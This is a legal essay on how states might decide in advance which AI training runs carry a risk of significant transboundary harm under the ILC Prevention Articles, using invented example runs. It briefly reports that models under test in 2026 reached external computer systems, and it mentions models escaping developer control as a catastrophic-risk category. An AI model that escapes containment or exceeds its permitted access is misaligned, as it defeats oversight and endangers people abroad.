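# Deciding in advance which AI training runs carry a risk of significant transboundary harm

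## What has to be decided, by whom, and when?

Under international law, a state must take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in other countries, known as transboundary harm. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held that Canada had a duty to keep a smelter's fumes from causing damage in the State of Washington. The duty also covers lawful activities. A state may allow a refinery, a dam or a nuclear plant, but it must find out beforehand whether the project endangers other countries, and it must keep that danger as low as it can.

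The duty to prevent significant transboundary harm may now apply to training runs for large AI models. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. The worry is that a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what AI systems can do, could help its users make a biological weapon or break into a hospital network abroad, or could do similar damage without being asked. A state that applies the duty to training runs must decide, before any harm appears, which runs carry a risk of significant harm to other states.

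### The Prevention Articles

The starting point is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law for the United Nations. Its 19 Prevention Articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit but that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm, meaning harm to persons, property or the environment in another state that is more than detectable but need not be serious. Most of the detail is in the accompanying commentary, which is divided into numbered paragraphs.

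*Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) traces the Articles to a gap in the Commission's work on the responsibility of states for wrongful acts, which began in 1955. Pemmaraju saw the text to completion as Special Rapporteur, the Commission member who prepares the drafts on a topic. The earlier work did not cover a state that acts lawfully and with due care but still injures its neighbours. In 1978 the Commission opened a separate project for this case, and it finished the part on prevention in 2001 and the part on who bears the loss in 2006. A training run therefore does not become unlawful merely because it falls under the Prevention Articles. Even if a state neglects its duty of prevention, the activity itself is not necessarily prohibited, as the Commission noted in paragraph (6) of its commentary to Article 1.

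The Prevention Articles are not a treaty. The Commission recommended that the UN General Assembly consider a convention based on them. The Assembly took note of the draft and expressed its appreciation, but went no further, and it has returned to the question every three years since 2007. The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*, a record of the 2019 debate in its legal committee, lists delegations that wanted to keep the Articles as non-binding guidance, others that already regarded them as customary law, and others that saw some use in a convention. Positions had hardly changed by 2022. According to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts*, Egypt asked for a binding convention, while Türkiye and New Zealand (speaking also for Australia and Canada) preferred the present form.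 The committee then proposed, in the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), that the Assembly commend the Articles to governments again and return to the matter at its 82nd session, which opens in 2027.

Some of the content may still bind states as customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. Pemmaraju considers that courts have confirmed the main components: the duty of due diligence, prior authorisation based on a risk assessment, and the duty to inform and consult the states at risk. Due diligence here requires states to make the efforts that the degree of risk calls for, not to guarantee that no harm occurs. Pemmaraju is describing the reception of a text that he himself brought to completion, and the decisions he relies on concern pulp mills on the River Uruguay, deep seabed mining, and a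 road and a dredging project along the San Juan River. They are good evidence of custom on environmental harm but only an analogy for training runs. The law on due diligence is also still developing. The Commission took it up as a separate topic in 2025, and *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that the first paper on the topic, by Special Rapporteur Penelope Ridings, acknowledged that the concept's legal character is unclear.

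It is also disputed whether the Prevention Articles cover harm done through computer systems, since they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Pemmaraju thinks that parts of the standard may apply to cyberattacks, but he also holds that risks unrelated to physical consequences need to be treated on a different basis. If harm done through computer systems does qualify, a state needs a way to tell the risky training runs from the rest.

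### From identifying an activity to authorising it

A state must first identify which activities carry the risk. In paragraph (5) of its commentary to Article 3, the International Law Commission explains that a state must take appropriate measures to identify such activities, as well as dealing with those it already recognises as risky, and that this obligation is a continuing one. The Commission also reads the duty to authorise as requiring a state to find out whether such activities are taking place within its jurisdiction.

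In paragraph (9) of the commentary to Article 7, the Commission ruled out requiring a full risk assessment for every activity. It pointed to general characteristics that give a first indication of risk, such as a factory's energy source, its distance from the border, or its use of a substance that a convention lists as hazardous. A simple first check of this kind is called screening. Because the Commission declined to attach a list of covered activities, each state has to devise its own.

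If screening raises a concern, an assessment follows. Article 7 leaves its content to national law, except that it must evaluate the harm the activity could do abroad to people, property and the environment. The state uses the assessment to determine the size and nature of the risk, and therefore which preventive measures to require.

If the assessment indicates a risk of significant transboundary harm, the State of origin must notify every State likely to be affected, meaning every state that faces the risk. The State of origin is the state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, someone plans or carries out the activity. It must also send the available technical information, which in the Commission's view includes the analysis behind the finding as well as the raw data. It must then wait up to six months for a response before making its decision.

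The state authorises or refuses the activity only after assessment and notification, although the Articles put authorisation first (Article 6), followed by assessment (Article 7) and notification (Article 8). States may choose the form of authorisation. An operator needs new authorisation for any major change to a risky activity, and for any change that would make a harmless activity risky. The Commission's examples of major changes include added production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology in an existing operation. Other states can ask for consultations but have no veto. Once the activity is under way, Article 12 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) requires the states concerned to exchange information relevant to prevention.

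The first step is to identify which activities may be risky. If a state never does this, it has nothing to assess and no one to notify. Pemmaraju recounts two disputes, decided together by the International Court of Justice in 2015, that show why this step matters. In the first, Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River. The Court held that it owed Costa Rica neither an environmental impact assessment nor a notification, because the dredging carried no risk of significant transboundary harm. In the second, Costa Rica had built a road along the same river. Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm, but the Court still found Costa Rica in breach for starting construction without an assessment. A state can therefore violate the duty to assess even when no harm results.

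### A public decision about a private activity

Private companies train most frontier models, but under the Prevention Articles the state must still decide whether a training run carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. According to paragraph (3) of the Commission's commentary to Article 5, the state must set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it, though it need not involve itself in a private enterprise's operations. Operators normally carry out the risk assessment under official guidelines. The Commission presumed, however, that the state would designate an authority to evaluate that assessment on the government's behalf, and that the state would accept responsibility for the authority's conclusions. The authority could therefore consider a developer's statement that its next model is safe, but that statement could not replace the authority's own decision.

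The Commission's commentary also cites the Sandoz accident of 1986, in which a Swiss company polluted the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

The case is harder when the government knows much less than the company. Pemmaraju describes how this problem divided the Commission after the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where the American company Union Carbide controlled and managed the plant. In 1989 his predecessor as Special Rapporteur, Julio Barboza, proposed that a state should have the obligations only if it knew, or had the means of knowing, what was happening. He later proposed presuming that the state knew unless the evidence showed otherwise, but this did not satisfy developing countries that relied on foreign companies. The final Articles use neither formula. The commentary to Article 3 sets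 out a middle position, in which the obligations apply if the state knew or should have known that the activity carried the risk, and the state must make reasonable efforts to inform itself. The Commission expected more of a state with a well-developed economy and administration than of a poorer one.

For AI, this places the greatest demands on the few rich countries where companies train frontier models. The developer knows how many chips it has reserved and how its unfinished model performs on tests, but a government learns these things only if it asks. A wealthy state that has set up no means of asking would find it difficult to claim that it didn't know.

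More than one state may have to decide whether a training run carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. A company can plan a run at its headquarters in one country and carry it out in a rented data centre in another, and the definition of State of origin covers both planning and carrying out. Where jurisdictions compete, the Commission gave precedence to the state on whose territory the activity takes place. Where several states have concurrent jurisdiction, each must comply, and they must act jointly when appropriate.

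### The life of a frontier model

When a state can decide depends on what can be known at each stage of a model's development. Development usually begins with a plan, though the stages overlap and developers repeat some of them. The developer settles the size of the model, the amount of data and the length of the run, and reserves a large cluster of specialised chips, often months ahead. It can then estimate the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training will use, by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each, the share of that speed that the cluster achieves in practice, and the duration. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

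A compute threshold attaches a legal duty or presumption to an amount of training compute. A state could use it earlier than the other two tools, because the figure is available before training starts. But compute measures what goes into a model, which may or may not be a good guide to what the model can do.

The second tool, the capability forecast, predicts what the finished model will be able to do. Developers can make one while still planning the run by training a series of small models with the same method, observing how performance improves with size, and extending the curve to the full-sized model. They can correct the forecast once the run begins to produce data.

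Pre-training comes next and typically takes weeks or months. The model receives a very large amount of text, code and often images, cut into small units called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The developer saves versions of the model during the run, called checkpoints, and can tell early on from the error curve whether the run is matching the forecast.

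Evaluations become possible once training produces a usable checkpoint. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the developer releases it externally. Testers may have the model find and exploit flaws in software, ask it laboratory questions relevant to building a weapon, or watch whether it tries to get around its instructions. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training is hard to test this way because it continues text and does not yet follow instructions reliably. If it shows little dangerous capability, that is only weak evidence of safety.

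Reinforcement learning then changes the model again and can add abilities that the pre-trained model lacked. The model attempts tasks, a program, a human or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks have the model write and run code or operate other software, so it is already acting on computer systems during training. This phase is as much a part of the training run as pre-training, so a compute figure that leaves it out is too low. Developers test further checkpoints during and after this phase, and the results become more informative as the model nears its final form.

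Before releasing a model, a company usually has its own staff use it for work such as programming and research. This internal deployment can last for weeks or months, or continue without any release. Harm at this stage is more than a theoretical concern, since in several incidents in 2026 models under test or in training reached external computer systems. The company may then release the model by offering it through a product or a programming interface, or by publishing its parameters for anyone to download. Once published, the parameters cannot be recalled. The state still has to consider the risk after release, because a model may become riskier when its developer trains it further or connects it to new tools. The Commission gave the similar example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake.

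Article 6 requires authorisation before the activity begins, and Article 8 can add up to six months of waiting, which may be longer than the whole of pre-training. To comply with both, a state has to make its finding at the planning stage, when it has a compute estimate and perhaps a forecast. Evaluations examine the model itself, so if the state waits for them, the training run will already be under way or over.

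## How likely and how serious must the harm be?

The International Law Commission's test, set out in Article 1, is whether an activity carries a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm". Article 2 defines that phrase, but neither article sets a numerical threshold. A state applying the test at the planning stage therefore has room for judgement about how probable and how severe the harm must be, and how much anyone could have known beforehand.

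### Probability and magnitude together

In paragraph (2) of its commentary to Article 2, the Commission explained that "risk of causing significant transboundary harm" refers to the combined effect of the probability of an accident and the magnitude of its injurious impact. It deliberately did not define "risk" and "harm" separately. It took the idea of a combined effect from the UN Economic Commission for Europe's 1990 code of conduct on accidental pollution of shared rivers and lakes. A state therefore cannot dismiss an activity merely because an accident is unlikely or the likely damage would be modest.

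Article 2 covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission associated the second kind of risk with "ultrahazardous" activities, which rarely cause harm but cause grave harm when they do. Its examples of specially regulated ultrahazardous fields were nuclear energy and outer space. The Commission explains in paragraph (3) that the definition begins with "includes" to indicate a spectrum, so a moderate chance of serious harm should also count. A very low probability of merely significant harm does not count, because otherwise the duties would apply to almost any activity.

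One way to make "combined effect" precise is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size. An even chance of 20 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths then count equally, because each has an expected toll of 10. The Commission did not adopt this formula, and it works badly for extreme cases. A one in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth has an expected toll of eight, so any activity with an imaginable route to extinction might qualify. The Commission required a "low" probability for disastrous harm but gave no figure below which a probability is too low to matter. Much of the dispute about AI concerns small probabilities of very large harm, where such a figure would be most useful.

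The answer also depends on what a state treats as one activity. Suppose companies in one country carry out 20 similar training runs in a year, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster abroad. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. A state that assesses the runs one at a time could find each one tolerable and still expose its neighbours to a substantial risk.

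### The meaning of "significant"

To be "significant", harm must be more than "detectable" but need not be "serious". According to paragraph (4) of the Commission's commentary to Article 2, the harm must have a real detrimental effect on something such as human health, industry, property, the environment or agriculture, and that effect must be measurable by factual and objective standards. States have to tolerate effects below this level, because every country affects others in the ordinary course of its affairs.

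Some older decisions used stronger words. The Trail Smelter tribunal spoke of "serious consequence", and the Lake Lanoux tribunal, in a dispute between France and Spain over a shared watercourse, referred to serious injury. The Commission's wording gives potential victims more protection.

Some kinds of AI harm are fairly easy to measure. If a model disables a hospital's computers, investigators can count the cancelled operations and any injured patients, and add up the repair costs. A gradual loss of trust in news or a fall in wages would be harder to bring within the test. The Commission intended to exclude harm from a state's monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, and required a physical link between the activity and its effects abroad.

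"Significant" also involves a value judgement that can change over time, as the Commission noted in paragraph (7). Its example was the loss of a resource that people did not yet value. Computer networks may be a comparable case, since a day without them was once an inconvenience for a hospital but may now endanger patients. Article 2 covers harm in another state whether or not the two countries share a border.

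### Three invented training runs

The training runs, probabilities and harms in the following examples are invented. The examples assume that harm done through computers can count as a physical consequence, which lawyers dispute.

| | What the developer plans | Estimated risk abroad | Position under Article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Train a model to find and exploit software flaws, with a badly secured internet connection | 60 per cent chance of 20 million dollars' damage and many postponed operations at foreign hospitals | Covered: high probability of significant harm |
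| Run B | Train a very large general-purpose model | 1 in 500 chance that it helps a small group to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people abroad | Covered: low probability of disastrous harm |
| Run C | Train a small model to translate manuals for household appliances | 1 in 20,000 chance that a mistranslation causes fires that injure 12 people abroad | Excluded: very low probability of significant harm |

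The Prevention Articles would cover Run A, even though nobody expects it to kill anyone, and Run B, even though 499 out of 500 such runs would do no harm of this kind. The injuries from Run C would be significant if they happened, but the state would not have breached the Articles by letting the company proceed without a permit.

Small changes can affect whether a run meets the threshold. If the developer of Run C retrained the model to translate dosage instructions for hospitals in 30 countries, both the probability and the magnitude of harm would rise, and the state would have to reassess the run. Run B could instead fall below the threshold. If its probability of harm were 1 in 500 million, the expected toll would fall from 200 deaths to 0.0002, which is smaller than the expected number of injuries from Run C. That is a good reason to exclude it, although the phrase "low probability of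 causing disastrous transboundary harm" does not make clear whether such a run is covered.

No authority could estimate these probabilities so precisely. Run A's probability is the easiest to estimate, because testers can observe how often similar models leave their test environments and how well the developer has secured its network. For Run B, the authority would have to estimate what the model will be able to do, who will obtain it, whether they will want to cause an epidemic, and whether they will succeed. An error in any of these estimates would affect the final probability.

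### How far "catastrophic" lies above "significant"

Legislators working on AI have preferred numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of several listed ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

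Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the same figures of 50 people and 1 billion dollars in its draft federal bill of October 2026. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a lower figure for damage. Its definition of critical harm, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), included mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight.

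These thresholds are far above "significant". In 1938 the Trail Smelter tribunal awarded the United States 78,000 dollars for damage done since 1932, which is less than 2 million dollars in today's money. One billion dollars is more than 500 times as much. Run A's 20 million dollars of damage would be only a fiftieth of the statutory figure. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident excludes even more cases. A hundred separate intrusions costing 20 million dollars each would do 2 billion dollars of damage without meeting it.

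Legislators can defend the high figures, because SB 53 regulates what developers publish and was not written to implement the Prevention Articles. The figures may be a reasonable rough guide to where "disastrous" harm begins. But a state that used them as its only test would miss runs likely to cause significant harm below that level. A run that was likely to kill 30 people in a neighbouring country, for example, clearly falls within Article 2.

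### What an informed observer could foresee

The size and probability of a harm matter legally only if someone could have recognized them in advance. In paragraph (14) of its commentary to Article 1, the Commission tied the existence of a risk to what a "properly informed observer" knew or ought to have known when the activity was carried out. This standard is objective, so an activity involves a risk if a competent outsider with the relevant information would see the danger, even if the developer sincerely believes that its model is harmless. Harm that no such observer could have foreseen does not prove that there was a risk.

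The duty of prevention is likewise limited to foreseeable harm. According to paragraph (5) of the commentary to Article 3, the State of origin generally does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. Under paragraph (18), the degree of harm must also be foreseeable. For a training run, this probably means that the state must be able to foresee the general kind and scale of harm. Requiring it to foresee the exact sequence of events would make little sense, since an operator who could predict that sequence would normally prevent it.

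For AI, it is hard to decide how much information the observer has. Someone relying only on published material would know little about an unreleased model, while someone inside the company could read its test results and incident reports. The phrase "ought to have had" suggests that the observer has the information a reasonable inquiry would produce. On this reading, a developer's confidential results count if the state could have obtained them by asking.

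A risk that was unforeseeable when training began may become foreseeable later. In paragraph (15) of the commentary to Article 1, the Commission gave the example of scientific research that reveals an inherent weakness in a structure or material already in use. Similarly, suppose that a year after a company trains a model, researchers publish an inexpensive method of drawing dangerous abilities out of models of that type. If no informed observer could have anticipated the method, the original training run did not involve that risk. But continuing to operate the model after publication could involve it, and so could the next training run.

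Because of such changes, a state's duty to identify risky activities continues after its first review. The Commission expected states to keep up with technological and scientific developments, and warned in paragraph (11) of the commentary to Article 3 that a standard of care reasonable at one time may not be reasonable later. The standard also rises with the danger, and ultrahazardous activities require much more careful policies and more vigorous enforcement. A state that classed Run B as ultrahazardous would therefore owe more care for it than for Run A.

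### When no one can state the probability

Article 2 requires a judgement about probability, but for the worst AI scenarios there may be no agreed estimate, or even agreement that the danger exists. Pemmaraju acknowledges the general problem that any assessment based on uncertain scientific evidence is bound to be subjective, and gives this as one reason why the Commission did not prescribe a uniform procedure.

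In paragraph (14) of the commentary to Article 3, the Commission stated that the duty of prevention could involve measures taken out of "abundant caution", even without full scientific certainty, to avoid serious or irreversible damage. It relied on Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, an influential statement of the precautionary principle. Under Principle 15, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Commission made the duty of prevention subject to each state's capacity.

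Druzin and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept but cannot quantify, and risks whose existence scientists dispute, and they put extinction by AI in the last group. They argue that the principle covers such disputes and has spread from environmental law to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. They also argue that the concern of many leading AI researchers is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Conclusive proof may come too late for states to act. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate, and base this obligation partly on the human right to life.

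The most useful authority for this argument is the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities* (2011). The International Seabed Authority had asked what obligations a state has when it sponsors a company that explores or mines the deep seabed. The tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber linked the precautionary approach to the state's general duty of due diligence. As Druzin and colleagues quote it, the duty applies where scientific evidence about the scope and possible effects of an activity is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregards such indications breaches its duty. AI training is similar in that a private company carries out the activity and a state has to supervise it with incomplete knowledge. But the Chamber was interpreting sponsoring states' obligations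 under the law of the sea and was concerned with damage to the marine environment.

The Institute of International Law, an association of scholars and practitioners, gave "plausible indications" a more exact role in its 2025 resolution, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*. Under Article 5, if there are such indications, a state must ensure an assessment before it undertakes or permits an activity. Under Article 6, it must notify other states if the assessment indicates a risk or if it otherwise becomes aware of one. The resolution also repeats the Commission's spectrum from probable significant harm to improbable disaster. It isn't binding, and it covers only the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Still, it offers a sensible way to apply the Prevention Articles under uncertainty,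 in which weak evidence is enough to require an investigation and the investigation determines whether the heavier duties apply.

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) supports regulation before harm occurs. According to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a summary by the law firm Hausfeld, the Court held that due diligence requires states to adopt rules and measures that achieve deep, rapid and sustained emissions cuts and "reduce the risk of significant harm occurring". The opinion is less useful for judging the probability of an AI catastrophe, because it concerned emissions whose effects scientists have measured for decades.

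The case for a binding duty of precaution on AI has weaknesses that Druzin and colleagues partly acknowledge in their notes. They cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who argued in 2007 that the precautionary principle in general international law applies only to the environment. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) remarked in 1998 that the principle had yet to be authoritatively formulated outside environmental law, and a WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The Seabed Disputes Chamber saw a trend in 2011 towards the principle becoming customary law, but a trend in environmental law does not necessarily extend to software.

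The demands of the precautionary principle are also disputed. It is easiest to defend as a permission to act. In its 1998 decision on hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that responsible governments may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from qualified and respected sources. A state that restricted training runs on the advice of a scientific minority could use this reasoning if another state challenged the restriction under trade law. An obligation to act is harder to establish, and a rule that developers must prove their models safe is harder still. In the 2010 Pulp Mills case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it. Druzin and colleagues favour reversing it for AI because developers have the information, but concede that this reading does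 not yet have sufficient international support.

### The objection that the estimates are worthless

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists and critics of AI regulation, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of an AI existential catastrophe. Forecasters can derive a probability from the frequency of similar past events or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but AI catastrophe has no precedent and no such theory. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of how well someone can judge a rare and unprecedented event, so governments that rely on these estimates would be treating guesses as measurements.

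Others object that precaution would hold back AI's benefits. Druzin and colleagues quote the law professor John McGinnis, who says AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, while there is no consensus about its existential risks. He would postpone regulation until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argue that precautionary policies limit innovation because of exaggerated fears.

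Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whose criticism of the precautionary principle McGinnis uses. Sunstein rejects broad versions of the principle because they can forbid both regulation and inaction. But he accepts precaution against a potentially catastrophic risk to which no one can assign a probability, provided that regulators choose the least costly means of achieving their ends. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly hold that the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown, but they reach a different conclusion about what governments should do. The disagreement is therefore about what should count as a potential catastrophe.

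The objection is right that a survey of researchers should not be enough to place every training run at the disastrous end of the spectrum. A survey about AI in general cannot distinguish Run B from Run C, so relying on it alone would remove the limit that the Commission built into Article 2. A plausible indication does not require a probability of extinction, but it should involve something more specific than a survey, such as a mechanism by which this kind of model could do harm, together with some evidence that the mechanism works. Test results from the developer's previous model would qualify, as would a past incident or an experiment in which a similar model gave useful help to people without expert training.

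The objection is weaker against a duty to investigate. McGinnis advises waiting for better knowledge but does not explain who will obtain it, and the Prevention Articles require the state itself to make reasonable efforts to do so. An inquiry is also much less burdensome than a prohibition, so the argument about lost innovation has less force at this stage. The hard case would arise if an investigation identified a believable route to disaster but could not determine whether its probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million. Article 2 does not resolve that case, and a state would have to consider how bad the disaster would be and how much it would cost the developer to reduce the risk.

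### Do public warnings mean that a state ought to have known?

Governments had been hearing about dangerous AI for several years before laboratories and scientists issued their public warnings of 2026. Druzin and colleagues list the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause, and a statement of March 2024 in which a group of leading scientists urged decisive action against catastrophic outcomes. In September 2023 the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, also told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In January 2024 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke at Davos of an existential threat. A government that had repeated the warning itself would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

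The 2026 warnings strengthen this point because laboratories know their own models better than outside observers do. The incidents in which models reached external computer systems happened that same year, so at least one kind of harm was no longer speculative. But the Commission asked whether the state should have known that the *given* activity carried the risk. A warning that future AI could be catastrophic does not identify a particular training run, and some qualified scientists disagree with it. A properly informed observer would also consider that a company may have commercial reasons to present its products as exceptionally powerful.

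General warnings therefore oblige a state to investigate, but they do not establish what the investigation will find. After 2026, a state in which companies train frontier models could not plausibly claim that it had no reason to investigate their training runs. More specific warnings are stronger evidence of risk. If a developer reported that its current model could guide a beginner through a difficult step in making a pathogen, an informed observer would expect a larger successor to be at least as capable, unless the developer had a good reason to think otherwise. The state would then have grounds to treat the successor as risky before its training began.

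By the reasoning of the Alabama arbitration of 1872, a state that had heard the warnings could not defend itself by saying that its domestic law gave it no power to demand test results from developers. The Commission discussed the case in its commentary to Article 3. The United States claimed that Britain had breached its neutrality by letting a Confederate warship leave a British shipyard. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal objected that this definition overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

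## Why did the International Law Commission refuse to list the covered activities?

With a list of covered activities, an official could look up "oil refinery" or "large dam" and know that a project needed an assessment, without estimating how probable or severe the harm might be. Governments and members of the International Law Commission suggested such a list at several stages of the drafting. In paragraph (3) of its commentary to Article 1, the Commission described the proposal as a list of activities in an annex, which states could later expand or shorten.

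In paragraph (4), the Commission reasoned that any list was likely to omit some dangerous activities and could soon be outdated by fast-moving technology. It also held that, outside a few fields, the risk depends mainly on "the particular application, the specific context and the manner of operation", which a general list could not capture. It did not consider a list essential, because the criteria in Article 1, such as the risk of significant harm and the physical consequences, already limit which activities are covered. However, these criteria give officials little help in determining whether a particular activity meets them.

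### Who wanted a list

A list became more practical as the Commission narrowed its project. The draft in the Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) had no list. It covered activities that carried a risk of significant harm and, in square brackets, activities that carried no such risk but caused significant harm anyway. Nobody could have listed the bracketed activities in advance, because they can be identified only once the harm occurs. By 1998 the Commission had dropped them and kept only the activities that carry a risk.

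The Commission's members disagreed about a list. According to the commentary on its 1998 draft (International Law Commission, 1998), some opposed any list for the reasons the Commission later gave in 2001. Others were more receptive but thought it premature to draw one up before the form, scope and content of the articles were settled. They preferred to leave the work to technical experts at a diplomatic conference that would turn the articles into a treaty. The General Assembly has never called such a conference, so no experts have met to write a list. The 2001 commentary gives the opponents' reasons but doesn't mention that other members were willing to leave a list to experts.

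The United Kingdom made the clearest case of any government for more precision. In comments published in the United Nations' *International liability for injurious consequences* (2000), it warned that states would interpret Article 1 differently and end up in avoidable disputes, and it considered a precise definition essential if the articles were to become binding. It suggested listing the activities, as the 1991 Espoo Convention on cross-border environmental impact assessment does. The state of origin could also be required to designate other risky activities, as the United Kingdom thought the 1998 Aarhus Convention on public participation in environmental decisions required. Alternatively, Article 1 could provide a framework for neighbouring states, or states in the same region or river basin, to agree more detailed lists.

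The Netherlands came close to the same position. It did not ask for a list in the articles, but complained that the draft did not oblige states to designate the activities that needed a permit. It also wanted states to pass laws requiring private companies to inform them of any hazardous activities. France, Lebanon and Turkey did not ask for a list, and Turkey objected that the new planning duties would fall mainly on developing countries, which still had to build up their industries. Only five governments had replied by April 2000, so these comments are weak evidence of what governments in general wanted.

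The Commission accepted part of the British argument. In paragraph (5) of its 2001 commentary to Article 1, it noted that states may specify covered activities in regional or bilateral agreements, or in the national laws that implement their duty of prevention. Britain had suggested that designation could be an obligation, but the Commission made it optional. A government may therefore list certain kinds of AI training in its own legislation, but the list does not excuse it from looking for risks elsewhere.

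### What the Commission allowed instead

The Commission exempted certain ultrahazardous activities from its argument that risk depends on context. Most of them are in specially regulated fields such as nuclear energy. It did not explain the exception at length, but the reason is fairly clear. A large power reactor contains enough radioactive material to endanger a neighbouring country whatever the electricity is for, so its type alone indicates a serious risk. States had also already agreed special rules for these fields, so a general annex would have added little.

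For other activities, the Commission relied on the "general characteristics" in paragraph (9) of its commentary to Article 7, which give a first indication of risk. There it pointed to lists of hazardous substances and to conventions in which states list activities that they presume to be harmful. An activity's inclusion in such a convention may signal that it falls within the Prevention Articles. The Commission's examples included the lists of hazardous and noxious substances in the Baltic Sea convention and an annex of dangerous waste installations in a European convention on civil liability. A state would treat an entry on one of these lists as a reason to look more closely, but would still have to judge the project itself.

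In its commentary to Article 1, the Commission objected to a list that would determine the scope of the Articles for every state, but it did not object to lists that help an official decide which projects to examine first.

### Lists, quantities and unknown effects

The Espoo Convention combines a list with case-by-case judgement. Appendix I lists types of project, including crude oil refineries, large thermal power stations, nuclear installations, motorways and large dams, and sets a minimum size for some of them. A state must carry out an environmental impact assessment for a listed project only if it is also likely to cause a significant adverse impact across a border. A refinery in the middle of a large country may therefore need no assessment under the Convention, even though refineries are listed.

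Article 2 of Espoo also lets any state concerned start discussions on whether to treat an unlisted project as if it were listed. Appendix III gives the general criteria for deciding this, which are whether the project is large for its type, whether it is in or near a sensitive or important area, and whether its effects are particularly complex and potentially harmful. A project far from the border can also be considered if it could have effects far from its site.

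The history of Appendix I supports the Commission's fear that lists go out of date. The parties adopted a revised list in 2004, with additions such as large wind farms, but it did not enter into force until 2017 because enough of the parties had to ratify it first.

The 1992 Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents covers an industrial activity if a hazardous substance is or may be present in at least the amount set in Annex I, and if an accident could have effects across a border. The limit is 25 tonnes for chlorine and only 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal. An operator can quickly check its stock against these limits. They are also reasonable indicators of danger, because toxicologists know roughly how much of each substance kills people and engineers can model how far a cloud would drift. A plant with 24 tonnes of chlorine is hardly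 safer than one with 25, but the states concerned can agree to treat it as covered.

The most recent of these treaties, the BBNJ Agreement, doesn't use a list at the first stage. Adopted in 2023 and in force since January 2026, it protects marine life in the high seas and the deep seabed, which are beyond national jurisdiction. Under Article 30, a state must screen a planned activity under its jurisdiction or control if the activity may have more than a minor or transitory effect on the marine environment, or if its effects are "unknown or poorly understood". The screening must describe the activity's purpose, location, duration and intensity, and initially analyse its possible impacts, including cumulative ones. If this gives reasonable grounds for believing that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes, the state must carry out a full assessment. If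 the state decides that no assessment is necessary, it must publish the information behind that decision.

The BBNJ Agreement's provision on unknown effects makes novelty a reason to investigate, whereas under a list or a quantity limit, a developer with a new technology has no duty until someone adds the technology to the annex. The Agreement's scientific body may also develop an indicative, periodically updated list of activities that do or do not require an assessment, which would guide states without limiting their duty to screen.

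These treaties all deal with the environment or industrial accidents, and none covers AI training. A state could borrow their methods, using the freedom the Commission left to national law.

### The dredging and the road

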